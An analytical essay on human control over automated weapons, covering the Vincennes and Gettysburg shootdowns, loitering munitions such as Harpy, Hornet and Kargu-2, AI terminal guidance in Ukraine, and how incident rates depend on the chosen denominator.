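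Friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences without naming a weapon. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that people familiar with the matter said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible, so Patriot is not the main suspected cause.

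## The shootdowns by USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

The US Navy has left more of the firing decision to people on its Aegis ships than the Army did with Patriot, but two Aegis cruisers have also fired on the wrong aircraft. On 3 July 1988, USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024, USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another.

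### What Vincennes recorded and what its crew reported

The main source is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had the crew's testimony and the ship's data tapes, which recorded the contacts second by second. The team did not have the airliner's black box, which only Iran could have supplied.

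The crew of *Vincennes* had reasons to expect an attack. The US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war. An Iraqi jet had mistakenly hit the frigate USS *Stark* the year before, and commanders had since reminded crews that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July weekend. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. *Vincennes* was firing at Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late.

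The ship's radar detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles, and the missiles hit it seven minutes later. The tapes show an ordinary airliner climbing inside its assigned corridor. The crew described something else:

| | Ship's recorded data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude around launch | About 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
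| Speed around launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | Nearly constant, towards the ship | Veering off the airway into an attack position |

Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Fogarty traced the false Mode II reply to a separate IFF console, which picked up replies only from the range its operator selected. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The operator had to move the range setting by hand, so it stayed on the airfield as the airliner flew away. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

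The supervisor announced an F-14, and another sailor labeled the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens. The ship's main computer never held a Mode II reply for this aircraft, but the large screens now showed the crew's mistake alongside accurate radar data.

The reported descent is harder to explain. The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who was passing track data over an internal voice circuit, began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was yelling. Three others on watch supported him, though perhaps not independently. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had confused range with altitude on his display, or had read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts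 the evidence to fit. One supervisor kept recalling an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty found the airliner had passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

A mix-up between track numbers might explain the wrong speed. The airliner began as track 4474 on the data link and then became track 4131. About two minutes before the launch, 4474 belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Fogarty ruled out a crossover because no two tracks had shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have looked up the old number. This is a guess, and the other aircraft's altitude of 11,900 feet doesn't fit the crew's reports.

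Other sailors on *Vincennes* were meanwhile announcing that the aircraft was climbing. The ship's radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, which matched the recorded data. The crew's mistaken version still reached Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving and outside its normal corridor.

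### How the inquiry explained it

Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He was giving most of his attention to the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots so that the other could fire threw books and equipment off the consoles. Rogers had told his superiors he intended to fire at 20 miles. He held off because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals, and the ship launched two missiles when the aircraft was about 10 miles away. The task force commander had agreed to the shot provided that *Vincennes* warned the aircraft first, but he had no usable data link to check the ship's reports.

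Rogers turned the firing key himself, so a person had to act before the ship fired. He got most of his information by voice. He relied on his air warfare adviser and did not normally read the track data on his own console, because he thought his operators were better trained to do it. The adviser, who was also handling radio reports on the gunboats and the aircraft, passed on the report of a descent without checking the display in front of him. An inexperienced officer had taken over the adviser's former post, which weakened what should have been a second check.

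Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably distorted the crew's judgement. He thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. But he judged that Rogers had acted prudently given what people told him, and recommended no discipline. He also held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" and issued the adviser a letter of censure. Crowe thought accurate altitude information probably would not have changed the outcome. The defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, had the censure withdrawn.

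Crist has the better argument. Fogarty himself called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Crowe reasoned that Rogers had to treat the aircraft as an enemy fighter as long as it might be one. By that standard, almost nothing on the ship's displays could have saved an airliner that did not answer the radio. The airliner's pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency.

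Other people nearby reached the right answer with similar information. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two sailors recalled judging the aircraft to be a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for this regular service. The frigate's captain also decided it was not a threat, though his task was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not fighting gunboats. On *Vincennes*, one officer saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers it was possibly a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

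### What the displays showed

Blame for the crew's mistakes can't be cleanly divided between the operators and Aegis, because the design of the displays made those mistakes easier to make and harder to catch. When Fogarty's findings leaked, though, Time's *blaming men not machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators and not on Aegis.

The captain and his adviser sat in front of four large screens that could show a track's course, speed and identity but not its altitude in real time. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing, they had to compare successive numbers on a smaller text display. One of the large screens drew the airway as a single line, slightly off its true centre, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Rogers counted the aircraft's position, 3 or 4 miles from the centreline, as evidence against it. The radar operators could not tell the aircraft's size, which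 might have distinguished an Airbus from a fighter.

Crowe made a similar criticism after he and Carlucci visited a mock-up of the system. He thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and that the large screens should show the vital data. Crowe also pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that people still had to judge this themselves. The crew therefore had to work out the aircraft's identity from clues that the displays presented badly.

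It is uncertain whether a better screen would have been enough. Investigators could not determine what the captain and his adviser had on their consoles. The adviser could have checked the correct altitude but did not, because he trusted the people reporting to him. But the word "ascending" in large letters beside the track would have contradicted the shouted reports where everyone could see it.

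### What the Navy changed after 1988

Fogarty recommended an option to display altitude on the large screens and a way to make the separate IFF console follow the selected track. He wanted crews to practise telling airliners from attackers, for example in live missile exercises where some target drones flew commercial routes. He also recommended that the air warfare adviser on *Vincennes* no longer double as a radio talker. Other proposals included having airliners cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet and giving ships better flight information.

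According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci said that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests to ensure that they were ready for combat. Fogarty considered the standard radio warnings ambiguous because pilots could not be sure which aircraft a ship was calling, so he drafted a version that included the aircraft's IFF code. Crist rejected it because he considered the task force's existing revision adequate.

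It is harder to establish how much these reforms changed what crews did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a 1991 Navy training manual which warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises crews to send aircraft to inspect a contact that does not reply. But if time is short, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

### How Gettysburg lost track of friendly jets

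In December 2024 *Gettysburg* ran air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*, which was fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. A year later the Navy released a 152-page investigation with many passages removed. Marine Corps Times published the fullest account of it.

*Gettysburg* had worked with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that the group launched at about 5 p.m. on 21 December (times here are GMT). Members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

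The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised *Gettysburg*'s commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. Link 16, the data link through which jets report their position and identity, had been unreliable for weeks and was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

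Other sources of information failed at about the same time. The watch team was changing shifts. The crew had to reduce the cruiser's radar coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing on the ship. The E-2D, the carrier's early-warning aircraft, had a radar fault. *Gettysburg*'s IFF had malfunctioned repeatedly during the deployment, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF had failed.

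Two returning F/A-18s appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew concluded that they were anti-ship cruise missiles. This was plausible because the strike group had shot down two real ones around that time, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The "unknown" label meant only that the system had not identified the jets, and the crew made the judgment that they were hostile.

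At 11:25 p.m., *Gettysburg* fired a missile at the first jet. The jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at the second jet, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

Somebody on a voice circuit said, "Stop shooting at us," and the strike group's lawyer, on the carrier, had noticed that a contact reported as a cruise missile carried friendly markings. The battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the strike group's admiral, could have ordered a stop to the engagement but gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after it was first reported. Only an order within about a minute could have prevented the second launch, but the rest of the delay left the third jet at risk. An order might not have worked,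 since TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

### Faults in the ship's picture

A Navy official told TWZ that the IFF problem "was across the board", not limited to *Gettysburg* or to cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. This is hard to reconcile with its own account of the IFF and radar faults, unless "mechanical" excludes electronics and software.

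Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy released its findings. His account is unofficial and cites unnamed people who knew about parts of the incident. According to Eyer, the ship automatically sends an encrypted Mode 5 query before any missile shot and will not fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. But Mode 5 replies, Link 16 identity reports and reports from the electronic warfare team were getting stuck in the ship's command software. The Navy had delivered the software without telling the crew about these faults.

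The official findings support part of Eyer's account. Investigators listed the failure to display Mode 5 replies among the ship's intermittent IFF faults and named Link 16 identity reports among its deficiencies. If Eyer is right about the safeguard, it prevented the ship from firing only when a reply got through. He adds that, with the group under attack, its ships had to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. A friendly jet could therefore become a permitted target if its reply was lost.

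Eyer also believes that some people knew the jet was friendly. One operator had received a friendly reply from it before the helicopter landed. Another had recognised the jet from its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the report did not get through. Someone on the carrier broadcast that the aircraft was friendly but did not repeat it forcefully enough. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), similarly blames a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that people did not press their doubts on those making decisions.

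### Who authorised the shots

The investigators attribute the decision to engage to Hodges. This suggests that a person approved the shots, which would fit the Navy's usual semi-automatic practice. But published accounts of the redacted report do not specify the Aegis mode or who physically released the missiles, so the captain could have authorised some form of automatic fire.

Eyer explains that the strike group's admiral also had authority over *Gettysburg* through "command by negation", which the battle watch captain exercised on the admiral's behalf. If Hodges approved each shot, the strike group had one human in the loop and another on the loop. The battle watch captain could have corrected Hodges, but silence counted as consent.

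According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, the investigators called Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it against all the information available to him, but acknowledged that earlier decisions and failures beyond his control had constrained him. Fogarty had judged Rogers mainly on what his crew told him. Rogers would probably have been judged more harshly under the later standard, because the correct altitude was available on his own ship.

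Hodges left his post in January 2025. Marine Corps Times writes that he was relieved, while The Washington Times (2025) reports that he left after a standard two-year tour, so his departure is weak evidence of punishment. A Navy official said that those involved had faced consequences, which could include losing a watch qualification, but would not publish the results.

### Testing the contrast between Army and Navy

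In November 2024, a month before the *Gettysburg* shootdown, CSET compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The systems have closely matching modes, but CSET argued that the Army had built in a "bias towards the system" and the Navy a "bias towards the human". Its evidence for the Navy included manuals that stress the crew's responsibility and the several trained sailors who help identify each track.

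CSET is only partly correct in treating *Vincennes* as the typical failure of the Navy's approach, in which people disregard a machine that is right. CSET writes that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the system had recorded only a Mode III code, which a military aircraft could also send. And the crew's first mistake was to trust a reading on an IFF console without checking where the signal came from. After that, they trusted each other over the rest of the equipment.

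*Gettysburg* fits the contrast even less well. Its investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, much as earlier inquiries had criticised Patriot crews. They also found an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Navy practice may have ensured that a person decided whether to fire, without ensuring that this person would doubt the display.

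The explanation may be that CSET's two "biases" combine the question of whether a person must approve the shot with the separate question of whether anybody checks the track independently. As with Patriot, an Aegis crew can keep full authority over firing while the computer assigns identities to tracks. According to CSET's comparison, Aegis can also remove tracks that it classifies as clutter.

CSET's broader conclusions are better supported. It argued that an organisation's training and procedures shape how people use automation, and the short time *Gettysburg* had spent with its strike group supports this. The shootdown also supports CSET's argument that a human in the loop can't prevent every accident. But a few accidents, in different wars and decades, can't show which service's approach is safer. That would require knowing how many engagements each service handled correctly and how many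 mistakes its crews caught.

### What a human decision adds

A person can add caution, as Rogers did by waiting while the airliner flew from 20 miles away to about 10, which gave the crew roughly another minute and a half. A machine set to fire at 20 miles would not have waited. But a machine that required a descending target or a Mode II reply would not have fired on Flight 655, because the ship's computer had recorded neither a descent nor a Mode II reply. Whether automation would have saved the airliner depends on which rule the crew would have entered.

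A person can also add information that is not in the track, which is probably the stronger reason to want a human decision. The *Gettysburg* crew was tracking aircraft returning to a carrier. Someone who knew the recovery plan, and knew that some jets were still in the air, would have had reason to doubt that the contacts were missiles, even with Link 16 and IFF broken. The watch team did not know this because its ship had been left out of the planning and the plan had changed. By the time the jets appeared as "unknown", the captain's approval added little to the machine's picture and his crew's interpretation of it.

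Involving more people in a decision to fire helps only if they have different information and can make themselves heard. On *Vincennes*, several sailors repeated the same false report that the aircraft was descending, while the officer who called out the right answer got only a raised hand in response. A captain with seconds left can't investigate every objection, but can decide beforehand that certain objections, such as a report that the target may be an airliner or a friendly jet, will stop the shot until somebody has checked the track.

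## Weapons that find their target after launch

Some weapons are launched without a particular target, whereas the captains of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* each fired at a particular track, though they badly misread it. The person who launches such a weapon approves a search, and that is often the last human decision. Stopping the weapon later requires a working radio link and a way to see what it is about to hit.

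### What the operator knows at the last moment

The simplest case is a missile that locks on before launch. A gunner aims at a tank, waits for the missile's seeker to lock on, and fires. The gunner knows which tank it is, and little will change in the few seconds of flight. If the missile has no link back to the launcher, nobody can recall it.

With automatic final guidance, also called terminal guidance, the operator makes the last decision later. The operator flies a drone by its camera and picks a target, and software then steers the drone into it. The operator knows what the camera showed at that moment and can usually break off the attack while the link works. If jamming cuts the link, the software can continue the attack, but the operator can no longer abort it. At 100 km/h a drone takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, long enough for someone to walk about 50 metres towards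 the target or away from it.

Designers could make such a drone disengage when it loses contact, as Trophy reportedly does on uncrewed vehicles. That would be safer for bystanders, but jamming would then defeat the drone.

Users know least about the coming attack when a weapon searches an area for its own target. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), includes a 2021 ICRC statement explaining that these weapons strike whatever matches a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack.

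Two Israeli loitering munitions show how much a camera and a data link can change the operator's role. Israel Aerospace Industries developed Harpy in the 1980s to attack air defence radars. According to an article from The Verge that Rešlová reprints, it can stay over an area for up to nine hours, scanning for radar emissions and diving on any source it finds. Crews often switch off their radars to hide, and the long flight time lets Harpy wait for them to switch on again.

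Harpy's launch crew chooses the kind of radar signal the weapon will home in on and the area it will search. The crew doesn't know whether a radar will come on there or who will be beside it. They receive no images from the weapon and cannot call it back.

Harop, a later weapon from the same company, carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can watch the target during the attack and abort if, for example, a civilian vehicle pulls up. This gives the operator more control, but only while the link works and the operator is paying attention.

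| Weapon | What a person chooses | What that person knows at the last moment of control | Recall after that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile locked on before launch | A particular object | What the sight or radar shows at launch | Only if the missile has a link |
| Drone with automatic final guidance | A particular object, picked in flight | What the camera shows, until the link fails | Usually possible while the link works |
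| Harpy | A type of radar and an area | Intelligence about the area before launch | None |
| Harop with an operator watching | A particular object, seen on camera | What the camera shows during the attack | Possible while the link works |

Once the person has made the choice in the second column, silence means that the attack goes ahead, whichever weapon it is.

### Why jamming favours automatic guidance

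Most of the recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where both sides rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera. Radio noise, including deliberate jamming, can cut the pilot off from the drone. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025, called standard FPV drones highly susceptible to jamming (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*). With automatic guidance, a drone can still hit its target after the pilot has lost contact.

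Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a weapon that depends on a communications link is useless without it. The group also points out that the risk of unintended attacks is highest when the link is lost, because nobody can recall the weapon.

An army can avoid this despite jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands and gives off no signal to jam. The pilot can keep watching and steering until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But the cable limits the drone's range, and Army Technology reports that fibre-optic drones may miss as much as 80% of the time.

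Automatic guidance is therefore most attractive at ranges a cable can't reach. Axe says it came into large-scale use on FPV drones in 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones in 2026. The middle-strike drones hunt Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

### Who picks the target for a Hornet

The best documented middle-strike drone is the Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. According to Forces News, it crosses the front by comparing the ground below with a stored map. It transmits only once it is far behind Russian lines, where it contacts its operator on unusual radio frequencies and sends back imagery. A person could therefore approve a target there even though the drone crossed the jammed zone without a link.

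Reports differ on whether a person always approves the Hornet drone's targets. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* cites an account in the German newspaper BILD, in which the software highlights and ranks objects and an operator approves the ones to attack. Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026) cites a defence source who said that most Hornet strikes used "AI guidance and targeting". That phrase could describe software that proposes targets or software that selects them. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) reports that the maker declined to comment on the piloting system, and concludes that the software's role in the decision to strike is very hard to establish.

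It is not known whether a Hornet attacks or flies on if it finds a truck and can't reach its operator. The operator's approval is required in practice only if it flies on.

A source close to the company told Janes (2026) that the software on its smaller drone, the Bumblebee, identifies targets and the operator chooses among them, and that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that Ukrainian loitering munitions release force without human approval in the final stage of an attack. The seller's account and these reports may both be true, if a person picks the target and the drone then finishes the attack alone.

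An operator who has a real choice may still have little information to base it on. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), reporting for Radio Svoboda, quote someone who praises the software because it can detect a target a kilometre away that the user may not see at all, and mark it with a square. An operator who approves a target on the basis of that square is trusting the software's classification, much as the Patriot crews trusted their system's.

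In one Ukrainian swarm, described in *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, a person decides what to attack, but the software largely decides how many bombs to use. The operator sets the zone beforehand, orders strikes on targets marked in video from a reconnaissance drone, and can abort the mission. The swarm works out when each bomber attacks, and the bombers continue until they register the target as destroyed.

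### How many drones have it

There seems to be no published figure for the share of Ukrainian or Russian drones with automatic final guidance. It appears to be common on middle-strike drones and probably still a minority feature on FPVs, based on the available numbers. Rozouvan's source counted more than 10,000 Hornets used against targets inside Russia in three months, a rate of about 40,000 a year. Axe puts Ukraine's own annual output at tens of thousands of middle-strike drones but millions of FPVs. Janes reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces were sent tens of thousands of Bumblebees, a small number compared with the millions of FPVs, although other companies also sell guidance modules.

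AI drones are harder to count because definitions differ. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, distinguished machine vision, which handles tasks the drone was trained for in advance, from AI that can select targets and adapt its flight without an operator. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* quotes the institute's finding that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. Axe's account shows how fast that changed, but the institute might class many of the drones Axe counts as machine vision only.

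"Autonomous" can also refer to navigation alone. Rozouvan cites a Russian security source who told the state news agency Tass that most of the Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly themselves along pre-programmed routes, while some that attack high-value targets remain under active control. If a drone follows a pre-programmed route to a refinery, people chose its target before launch.

There is less evidence on Russia's drones. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports only that Russia had partly integrated AI into the strike drones it sends against Ukrainian cities. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that both sides' drones sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own.

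### What the hit rates are worth

None of the official Ukrainian figures separates automatically guided drones from the rest. Ukraine's defence ministry recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, almost a third of them on personnel, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Calculating a hit rate would also require the number of attempts, and comparing guided with unguided drones would require hits and attempts for each type. Units also earn points for confirmed hits under a bonus system that uses these figures, so they have a reason to record every success but no similar reason to record misses.

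The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) reports a success rate of more than 60% for interceptor drone missions. But these drones attack other drones in the air, and the figure does not separate interceptors with automatic guidance from those without it. Such guidance had only recently spread to interceptors.

The highest figures are used to promote particular products. TFL-1, a guidance module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, is said to raise the success rate up to fourfold, and the Bumblebee is said to have a direct-hit rate above 70%. A fourfold gain is possible only if no more than 25% of manually flown drones hit, because the rate with the module can't exceed 100%. The fourfold figure probably applies to heavy jamming or unskilled pilots, and the average gain must be smaller.

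It is reasonable to believe that automatic guidance helps, because armies under pressure keep buying it and it solves a problem that pilots describe first-hand, but the size of the benefit is unknown. A hit rate measures only whether the drone reached the object that a person or machine selected, so striking a civilian truck counts as a hit if the truck was the selected object.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

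The most famous claim that such a weapon has killed on its own is older than most of the Ukrainian evidence. It comes from two paragraphs in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was monitoring an arms embargo. In 2020, the Tripoli government's forces, with Turkish support, drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, and other loitering munitions had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

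The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. Several news outlets took a passage about it in a 2021 UN report on Libya to mean that autonomous robots might have hunted people for the first time.

The panel did not report that. Its sentence covers several kinds of weapon joined by "or" and does not describe a particular attack with a date, place or victim. The remark about connectivity describes the weapons' programming. It does not establish whether any of them attacked without a link, or whether an operator had already picked the target.

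The evidence that the drones killed anyone is also weaker than it looks. The Verge's article, otherwise cautious, reports that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" as a result of the drones. But in the panel's text, "These suffered significant casualties" directly follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems and seems to refer to them. The government side was also firing howitzers and rockets in the same offensive, so even a confirmed death would be hard to attribute to a Kargu-2.

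The panel's firmest finding was that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. Its table of embargo violations lists the weapon as a transfer by Turkey, identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. The same table lists a Harpy, which its maker calls an autonomous weapon, identified in April.

Specialists read the passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the weapon could be used autonomously but saw no proof that it had been. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised algorithms able to respond to targets including a "person". Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reports that STM denied, after the report came out, that the weapon could strike autonomously. Both statements suited the company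 when it made them, so neither is strong evidence of what the weapon could do.

McDonald's reading is safer. An autonomous attack in Libya is plausible, but showing it happened would take the weapon's log, or testimony from the crew about whether the link was up and whether a person selected the target. Wreckage and video from the ground are not enough because, as Kallenborn observed, a Kargu-2 that selects its own target looks exactly like one under manual control.

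### Limits on type, area and time

If nobody can intervene after launch, people can control the weapon only through the limits they set beforehand. The ICRC's 2021 statement lists the main ones: the type of target, the area, the duration, the scale of use, and the situations in which a force may use the weapon. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) also reports support for keeping some possibility of human intervention throughout, based on a European research project that consulted 47 experts.

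The sensor enforces a limit on target type. Harpy responds only to radar emissions, so it won't home in on a house or a bus. A limit on area keeps the weapon inside a boundary, but this works only if the weapon can locate itself accurately, and an enemy who jams satellite navigation may cause position errors. When a time limit expires, the weapon needs a safe way to end its search, such as flying home or destroying itself, so that it doesn't lie on the ground as an unexploded bomb. Self-destruction doesn't prevent mistakes the weapon makes before the time is up.

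The area a weapon searches and the time it spends searching determine how many harmless objects it could mistake for targets. In a hypothetical example, a weapon looking for military trucks flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip 1 km wide, so it searches 100 square kilometres an hour. There is one civilian truck for every 10 square kilometres, and the software mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for military ones. If the weapon passes *n* civilian trucks and meets no real target first, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. In an hour it would pass about 10 civilian trucks, which gives a chance of about 18%.

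| Search time | Area searched | Civilian trucks passed | Chance of attacking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 km² | 1 | 2% |
| 1 hour | 100 km² | 10 | 18% |
| 9 hours | 900 km² | 90 | 84% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. The calculation treats each truck as an independent trial, but real errors tend to cluster. A model that misreads one local type of truck will probably misread all trucks of that type. For the same average error rate, clustering makes a search less likely to end in a wrongful attack, so the table probably overstates the risk of the longer searches. But the error rate may be higher in the field than in tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that accuracy can fall sharply when conditions differ from those a model was trained on, and gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany.

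### Whether a narrow target type keeps the decision human

The case that people still decide what is attacked is strongest for Harpy. People decide that a certain kind of enemy radar is a lawful target anywhere in a certain area, and the weapon carries out that decision. Kallenborn points out that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack, whereas image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. On this view, the launch crew doesn't need to know which radar the weapon will hit, because its decision would be the same for all of them. The ICRC, which wants new treaty rules, accepts that current use of such weapons is "highly constrained", mostly against military objects, for limited periods, in places without civilians and under close supervision.

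The main objection is that the crew's knowledge goes out of date while the weapon flies. Limiting the weapon to a narrow type of target prevents it from aiming at civilians, but it can still kill civilians near the target. In nine hours, people fleeing on foot could walk 40 km and stop to rest beside a radar that stood alone at launch. The radar would still be a military object, but the law also requires attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and by then nobody could do that for this attack.

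Surrender raises a similar problem. Retreating soldiers generally remain lawful targets, while those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight do not. A weapon that detects people with rifles may not distinguish between them. The ICRC would rule out using autonomous weapons against people. Attacking only equipment helps, but equipment can change hands. On 18 May 2020 the Tripoli government's forces captured a nearly intact Pantsir at Watiyah air base. If they had earlier launched a weapon that homed on Pantsir radars, and somebody had switched on the captured system's radar, the weapon could have struck it even though it now belonged to their side.

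The argument from narrow types therefore holds best when the type is a reliable sign of military use and the surroundings are unlikely to change during the search. Harpy searching over a remote battery for half an hour comes close to meeting both conditions. A truck is a much poorer sign of military use. BILD's footage shows Hornets hitting Kamaz and Ural trucks, makes that civilians also drive, and Forces News describes so many Hornets along the highway linking Russia to Crimea that they appear to patrol it. There, a person who looks at each target before the strike provides a check on military use that the target type alone can't.

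Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use, but that once AI selects and attacks targets by itself, it is harder to reconstruct who made a decision and why. If commanders recorded the permitted target type, the boundary, the expiry time and the age of the intelligence at launch, investigators could use that record to judge their decisions. Shorter searches would help more, because someone has to look at the area again for each new launch.

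## What incident records can and cannot show

A good launch log helps investigators explain one attack. To estimate how often such attacks go wrong, they would also need to count the occasions when nothing went wrong, and militaries rarely publish that count.

### Choosing a denominator

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 look alarming or negligible depending on what they are divided by. Hawley divides by engagements. US batteries engaged 11 targets and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. Dividing by the coalition's 41,000 or so sorties gives about one loss per 20,000. An Army officer chose sorties when he defended the system in Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*. He counted 15,800 of them by mid-April 2003 and put Patriot's success at not engaging them at 99.8%. (He undersold his case, since two losses in 15,800 sorties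 would make it 99.99%.)

The engagement rate matters to a crew deciding whether to believe a label, because it measures how often the target was friendly when Patriot fired. But it also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at the defended areas instead of nine, and Patriot had hit the same two jets, the rate would have been about 2%, even though the system would have been no better at telling a jet from a missile. The sortie rate is closer to a measure of a pilot's risk, but it probably understates the risk to pilots who flew near a battery, since the total presumably includes many who didn't.

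Eleven engagements is also a very small sample. If they were independent trials with the same chance of error, a standard 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 2% to 52%.

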